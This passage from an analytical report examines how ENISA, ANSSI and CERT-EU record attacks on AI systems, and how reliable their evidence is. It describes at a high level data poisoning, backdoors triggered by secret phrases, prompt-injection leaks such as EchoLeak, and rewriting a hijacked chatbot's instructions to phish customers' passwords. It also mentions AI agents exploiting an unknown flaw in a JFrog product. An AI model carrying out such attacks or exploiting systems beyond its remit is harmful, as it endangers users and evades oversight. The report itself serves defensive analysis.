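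ANSSI considered three kinds of AI-specific attack less credible in the near future: poisoning, extraction (recovering confidential data or parameters from a model) and evasion (altering an input so that the system misjudges it). One of its examples is an attacker poisoning a warehouse's video surveillance so that it ignores anyone wearing a certain colour, which ANSSI says would be particularly complex and need extensive preparation. The Flodrix attackers, by contrast, used code they had found on GitHub.

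The evidence so far supports ANSSI's assessment. Poisoning is still at level one. EchoLeak, which is closest to evasion of ANSSI's three categories, is at level two. In the older cases that Marchal and colleagues collected, extraction appeared only in research and testing.

ENISA attributes 60.4% of the unauthorised access it recorded in 2025, across systems of every kind, to exploited flaws. Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* counts 1,243 known flaws in language-model tools and applications. The main types, all much older than chatbots, are code injection, server-side request forgery and path traversal, where an attacker makes a server read or write files outside its intended folder. Many of these 1,243 flaws may never be exploited.

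Part of the difference in evidence arises because some attacks are easier to observe than others. Anyone can put a vulnerable Langflow server online and record each command an intruder types. A decoy for prompt injection would need a convincing mailbox, an AI assistant and someone to ask the assistant questions. ANSSI warns that the root cause of an error or unexpected behaviour in an AI system is particularly difficult to find, which makes suspected attacks difficult to investigate. Successful AI-specific attacks could be more common than the public record suggests, though they would have to be far more common to outnumber attacks on exposed servers.

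AI still makes a difference to these attacks. Reiter and colleagues point out that many AI products are new and that companies adopt them very quickly, sometimes overlooking basic security. Langflow's makers designed it to let people share their applications on the internet, and a typical server has computing power and keys to other systems. An attacker can use a familiar technique but choose an AI server because of what it contains.

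A conventional break-in can also lead to an AI-specific attack. Someone who takes over a Langflow server could rewrite the instructions of a company's customer-service chatbot so that it asks customers for their passwords. Installing the update would fix the flaw but leave the altered instructions in place. To find the changes, the company would need to compare the chatbot's instructions, connected tools and data with a clean copy saved before the break-in.

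## How far the evidence behind the reports can be trusted

The public mostly learns of attacks on AI systems when a victim, a researcher or a security company chooses to publish an account. ENISA relies largely on such accounts. Boutemeur and colleagues took the 4,875 incidents in the 2025 edition mainly from open sources, and according to Pogorelec, ENISA did the same for the 8,257 in the 2026 edition. Member states and members of ENISA's partnership programme contributed anonymised information to both editions.

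CERT-EU defends the institutions it reports on, so it can record cases that never reach the press. In 2025 it directly observed 178 cases of malicious activity against 90 partner organisations, and tracked activity affecting 32 service providers. However, it sees only a small part of Europe.

### Whether ENISA would record an attack on AI

The 2025 edition of ENISA's report defines an incident as an event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems, networks or data. This is broad enough to include an AI assistant leaking a mailbox or the poisoning of training data. It doesn't include a flaw that nobody has exploited, so EchoLeak should not be among the 4,875 incidents, even though the report mentions it.

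The difficulty comes when an analyst has to classify the incident. Boutemeur and colleagues give five ways in which attackers got in:

- phishing (about 60%)
- exploited vulnerabilities (21.3%)
- botnets (9.9%)
- malicious applications (8%)
- insiders (0.8%)

The five categories add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a separate AI category. An analyst could file a theft through an AI office assistant under phishing or vulnerabilities, and a malicious model file under malicious applications. Poisoned training data fits none of the five. The report's four threat categories (mobile, web, industrial systems and supply chain) add up to 98.5%, so an unnamed AI category could account for at most 1.5%.

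The 2026 edition has the same gap. ENISA's press release lists the main categories as cybercrime, state-linked activity, foreign information manipulation, hacktivism and vulnerabilities, and an attack on an AI system could belong to any of them.

Many records also lack detail. Boutemeur and colleagues could not assign 28.5% of their incidents to a sector, usually because the source was too vague. A source without enough detail to identify the victim's sector is unlikely to show that the intruder came in through an AI gateway.

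The vulnerability appendix in the 2025 edition omits some AI flaws. It lists 30 vulnerabilities with 2025 CVE numbers but leaves out the Langflow flaw, CVE-2025-3248, although attackers were exploiting it well before the reporting period ended. The Copilot flaw and CVE-2024-27564 are also missing.

ENISA's intrusion figures are also skewed towards attacks that the attackers make public. Intrusions made up 17.8% of the incidents in the 2025 edition, or about 870. In 68.6% of these, roughly 600, the stolen data ended up for sale on criminal forums. These advertisements show what the thief has, but often not how the thief got it. If somebody stole a company's contracts through its AI assistant and offered them for sale, ENISA would probably record the theft as an ordinary data breach.

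### What the reporting periods leave out

ENISA's reports usually cover July to June, according to its web page *Cyber Threats*. The 2025 edition followed that pattern, but the 2026 edition covers the calendar year 2025, so the two overlap by six months and together cover 18 months instead of 24.

The figures from the two editions are also hard to compare. ENISA recorded about 870 "intrusions" in the 2025 edition and classed 39.5% of incidents, or about 3,260, as "unauthorised access" in the 2026 edition. Break-ins in Europe are unlikely to have nearly quadrupled between two periods that share six months. ENISA probably collected more incidents, or included more of them under the new label.

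Both the 2025 and 2026 editions may miss attacks that are disclosed long after they happen. The cut-off date for the 2025 edition was 30 June 2025. If someone broke into an AI system in November 2024 and the victim disclosed it in September 2025, the 2025 edition would miss the case, and the 2026 edition would include it only if ENISA dates incidents by when they become public.

Neither edition covers 2026, the year of the LiteLLM, Mistral and Hugging Face cases. If ENISA keeps to the calendar year and publishes in September again, it will report the March attack on LiteLLM 18 months after it happened. ANSSI published its synthesis on 4 February 2026, only five weeks after the end of the year it covers, but some of its evidence was already two or three years old.

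### Who the agencies cite

The paragraph on AI as a target in ENISA's 2025 report has six footnotes. Five cite security companies: ReversingLabs, Pillar Security, Socket, Aim Security and Veriti. The sixth cites the study of misuse by Marchal and colleagues, who worked at Google. The paragraph also mentions Langflow, but gives no separate source for it.

ANSSI cites 16 sources in the section of its synthesis on attacks against AI systems:

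| Type of source | ENISA, 2025 paragraph | ANSSI, 2026 section |
|---|---|---|
| Security companies | 5 | 3 |
| Research papers and summaries of them | 1 | 2 (both on the 250-document experiment) |
| News media | 0 | 6 |
| Official bodies | 0 | 3 |
| Other | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 16 |

ANSSI cites a wider range of sources, but few of them describe an attack. The three official sources are its own security guide, NIST's classification of attacks, and a VIGINUM report on AI and information manipulation. Of the six news articles, two are about how the chatbots DeepSeek and Grok answer political questions, and one is about Samsung employees who accidentally leaked company secrets. Only the *Les Echos* article on stolen ChatGPT accounts clearly reports a crime against users of an AI system. ANSSI relies entirely on security companies for its claims about the AI supply chain. ENISA also cites one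 of these sources, the Socket post on slopsquatting, so the two agencies do not independently confirm each other on that point.

ENISA uses words such as "likely" to distinguish its own assessments from other people's findings. Boutemeur and colleagues write, for example, that criminals who targeted IT suppliers were "highly likely" trying to make their attacks more efficient. The paragraph on AI as a target contains no such wording, so by this convention its findings are other people's, even where it begins with "Also observed".

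Security companies earn more when their customers worry. They can encourage that worry without inventing anything, by choosing which dangers to research, giving a technique a memorable name, or counting attempted attacks instead of successful ones. An agency that relies on these companies for facts may also adopt their priorities.

But these companies have most of the data, because they have software on their customers' computers, scan public package indexes continuously and run decoy servers. Without citing them, an agency could write very little about attacks on AI.

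Many of the security companies' claims are easy to check. JFrog independently described the malicious PyPI packages that ReversingLabs had found, and Microsoft confirmed Aim's discovery. Veriti's claim about OpenAI's ChatGPT fails this kind of check, because the public record of the flaw lists a different product. ENISA could have found that record in a few minutes. Its failure to check what security companies wrote is a bigger problem than its reliance on them.

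### Faulty footnotes and the use of AI at ENISA

Some of ENISA's sources could not be found. According to heise's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a German university of applied sciences, found many broken links in two ENISA reports from October and November 2025. In one of the reports, 26 of 492 footnotes were wrong.

Some of these broken links had probably never worked, even though links often break because a website has moved its pages. One supposedly led to a Microsoft page about the Russian hacker group APT29 and had that name in its address, but Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard. A language model could easily make up such an address from the group's better-known name. Christian Dietrich, one of the researchers, said that the missing checks would have taken only one click.

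ENISA admitted "deficiencies", took responsibility and blamed human error. It said that AI had been allowed to make "minor editorial revisions". This does not fully explain how web addresses changed, since polishing a sentence should not alter them. Perhaps the tool rewrote the footnotes as well as the text, and nobody compared the result with the original.

*The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, a commentary from Stanford University's CISAC, describes documents from ENISA, the South African government and the White House as built partly on research that did not exist. This is probably too harsh on ENISA, because a wrong address does not prove that the statement it supports is false or that no real source exists. The count also recorded no faults in the other 466 footnotes.

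The dates match the *Threat Landscape 2025* and a report on public administration, both of which ENISA has revised. The log at the end of the *Threat Landscape* has two entries, for December 2025 and January 2026, and both read "References edited". On 9 January 2026, ENISA added a notice to the public administration report (ENISA, 2025) that it had corrected "some broken links and typos". Neither the log nor the notice identifies the footnotes or mentions AI. Someone who downloaded the *Threat Landscape* in October 2025 would have to compare the versions line by line to find out which sources had changed.

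ENISA's corrections did not fix the errors in the text. The January version still attributes CVE-2024-27564 to OpenAI's ChatGPT, describes the Copilot flaw as remote code execution and refers to "model poisoning techniques" in its summary. A check for dead links would not have caught them, since all six sources in the paragraph on AI as a target exist. These errors matter more than the 26 bad footnotes to a reader who wants to know about attacks on AI.

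ANSSI's references contain careless errors of a kind that people can make without AI. ANSSI lists JFrog's post under the author "ADIA" and an article by the security company Proofpoint under what looks like a leftover database label. It also dates the Samsung leak to June 2023 but cites an article from April 2023. These errors don't change ANSSI's conclusions about the threat.

ENISA adopted a policy on its own use of AI in April 2026. The public version (ENISA, 2026) forbids using AI to draft ENISA's public documents or significant portions of them, but allows AI to help with structure and editing. People must verify the references and footnotes before publication, and authors must always acknowledge the use of AI. The policy also forbids using AI as the only method of analysing public data.

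In a disclaimer in the 2026 *Threat Landscape*, ENISA writes that it made limited use of AI to help collect and process the data, that experts reviewed all the results, and that the report contains no AI-generated content. It adds that all references were accessible at the time of publication. This should prevent a repeat of the dead links, but an accessible reference can still be wrong, as Veriti's was.

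ENISA's disclosed use of AI has thus moved from editing the text to handling the data. Mistakes there will be harder for outsiders to spot than a faulty link, which anyone can click on, because hardly any of them can check how ENISA sorted 8,257 incidents. Expert review is a sensible safeguard if the experts check individual records, not just the totals.

### New duties to report attacks

Since 11 September 2026, ENISA has had a source that does not depend on what companies choose to publish. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, a page on the EU's law on the security of digital products, manufacturers must from that date report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security.

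According to ENISA's factsheet *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an incident or an actively exploited vulnerability, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month of the fuller notification for an incident. The duty also covers organisations that look after open-source software, to the extent that they help develop it. This matters for AI because developers build many AI applications with open-source tools.

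The reports go through a single online platform, which was live by mid-September (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). The platform passes them to ENISA and the national incident-response teams concerned. *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026) describes the reports as public, but the factsheet mentions only authorities as recipients and refers to measures that protect confidentiality. The public will therefore probably learn about most cases from later summaries.

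The law counts a vulnerability as actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has abused it without the system owner's permission. The law should bring cases like the exploited flaws in Langflow to ENISA's attention. Attackers also compromised LiteLLM twice in 2026, first in March, before the reporting duty began, and again on 21 October, after it began. The October attack reached customers through the product's own releases. Whether LiteLLM had to report it depends on how the law applies to its product.

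Other attacks on AI would escape this duty:

- **Flaws found by researchers.** Nobody is known to have abused EchoLeak, so a similar discovery today would not require a report.
- **Behaviour that the maker does not consider a flaw.** Cursor and GitHub told users that reviewing the assistant's code was their own responsibility. A company that takes this view may see nothing to report.
- **Products made to be malicious.** The author of postmark-mcp, the package that copied users' emails, would hardly have notified the authorities.
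- **Stolen accounts.** An infostealer on a user's own computer does not exploit a flaw in the chatbot.
- **Intruders without malicious intent.** OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown flaw in a JFrog product, but it is debatable whether they were a "malicious actor".

Brombach adds that problems confined to a manufacturer's development environment count only if they could compromise its products. A company that finds poisoned training data and discards the model before release would probably not have to tell anyone.

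Two other EU laws fill some of the gaps. Under the NIS2 Directive, an organisation that suffers an attack must report it if the incident is significant and the organisation belongs to one of 18 sectors, such as health, energy or public administration. A hospital whose AI assistant leaked thousands of patient files would probably have to report the leak. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and also has reporting rules for high-risk AI systems. Its definition of a serious incident centres on harm such as deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure or violations of fundamental rights, so the theft of a company's merger plans would be unlikely to qualify.

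| Law | Who reports | What it could reveal | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products | Exploited flaws in AI tools; compromised releases | The number of victims; stolen accounts |
| NIS2 Directive | Organisations in 18 sectors | Serious break-ins through an AI system | Minor incidents; most small companies |
| AI Act | Providers of certain AI models and systems | Incidents that cause serious harm | Quiet theft of business documents |

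All three are limited because nobody can report an attack they have not noticed. The reports would also add little to the count of attacks on AI unless the authorities record that an AI system was involved.

The rules may change again. In January 2026 the Commission proposed amendments to NIS2 and a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act that would strengthen ENISA's operational role, according to EuRepoC (2026), a research project that collects data on cyber incidents. In its November assessment, ENISA called for better systems for sharing intelligence, as Kitson reports.

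### Few attacks or poor detection

The small number of recorded attacks on AI could mean that few occur or that most go undetected. The areas people have searched thoroughly give some indication of which is true, and the answer differs by type of attack.

Attacks on exposed servers and in public package indexes are common, and researchers detect them well, as VulnCheck's decoys and the quick removal of malicious packages show. If few of these attacks appear as attacks on AI in European threat reports, that is mainly because of how the agencies sort their cases and how late they publish them. The victims are harder to find, because a company that replaces its stolen keys may never tell anyone about the theft.

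Prompt injection is harder to judge, because hardly anyone except the providers can search for thefts. ENISA and ANSSI both describe criminal chatbots and services for getting around the restrictions on commercial ones, and ANSSI notes that criminals sell these on forums and Telegram. A reliable way of emptying mailboxes through an AI assistant would also be worth money, but neither agency describes anyone selling one, which is some evidence that criminals seldom use prompt injection. They also have little need for it while stolen passwords still work. The lack of reported sales is not evidence about spies, who have no reason to advertise.

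The lack of known cases of poisoned training data is weak evidence that such attacks are rare. Suppose an agency has a one-in-20 chance of learning of each attack, independent of the others. After ten attacks, there would still be a 60% chance that it had heard of none. That chance would fall below 5% only after 59 attacks, or after five if the agency had a one-in-two chance of learning of each.

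Nobody knows what share of attacks is detected, but for a backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase, it is probably closer to one in 20 than to one in two. ANSSI's statement that it knows of no incident is therefore good evidence that there have not been hundreds of such attacks within its view, but the agency could easily have missed a dozen.
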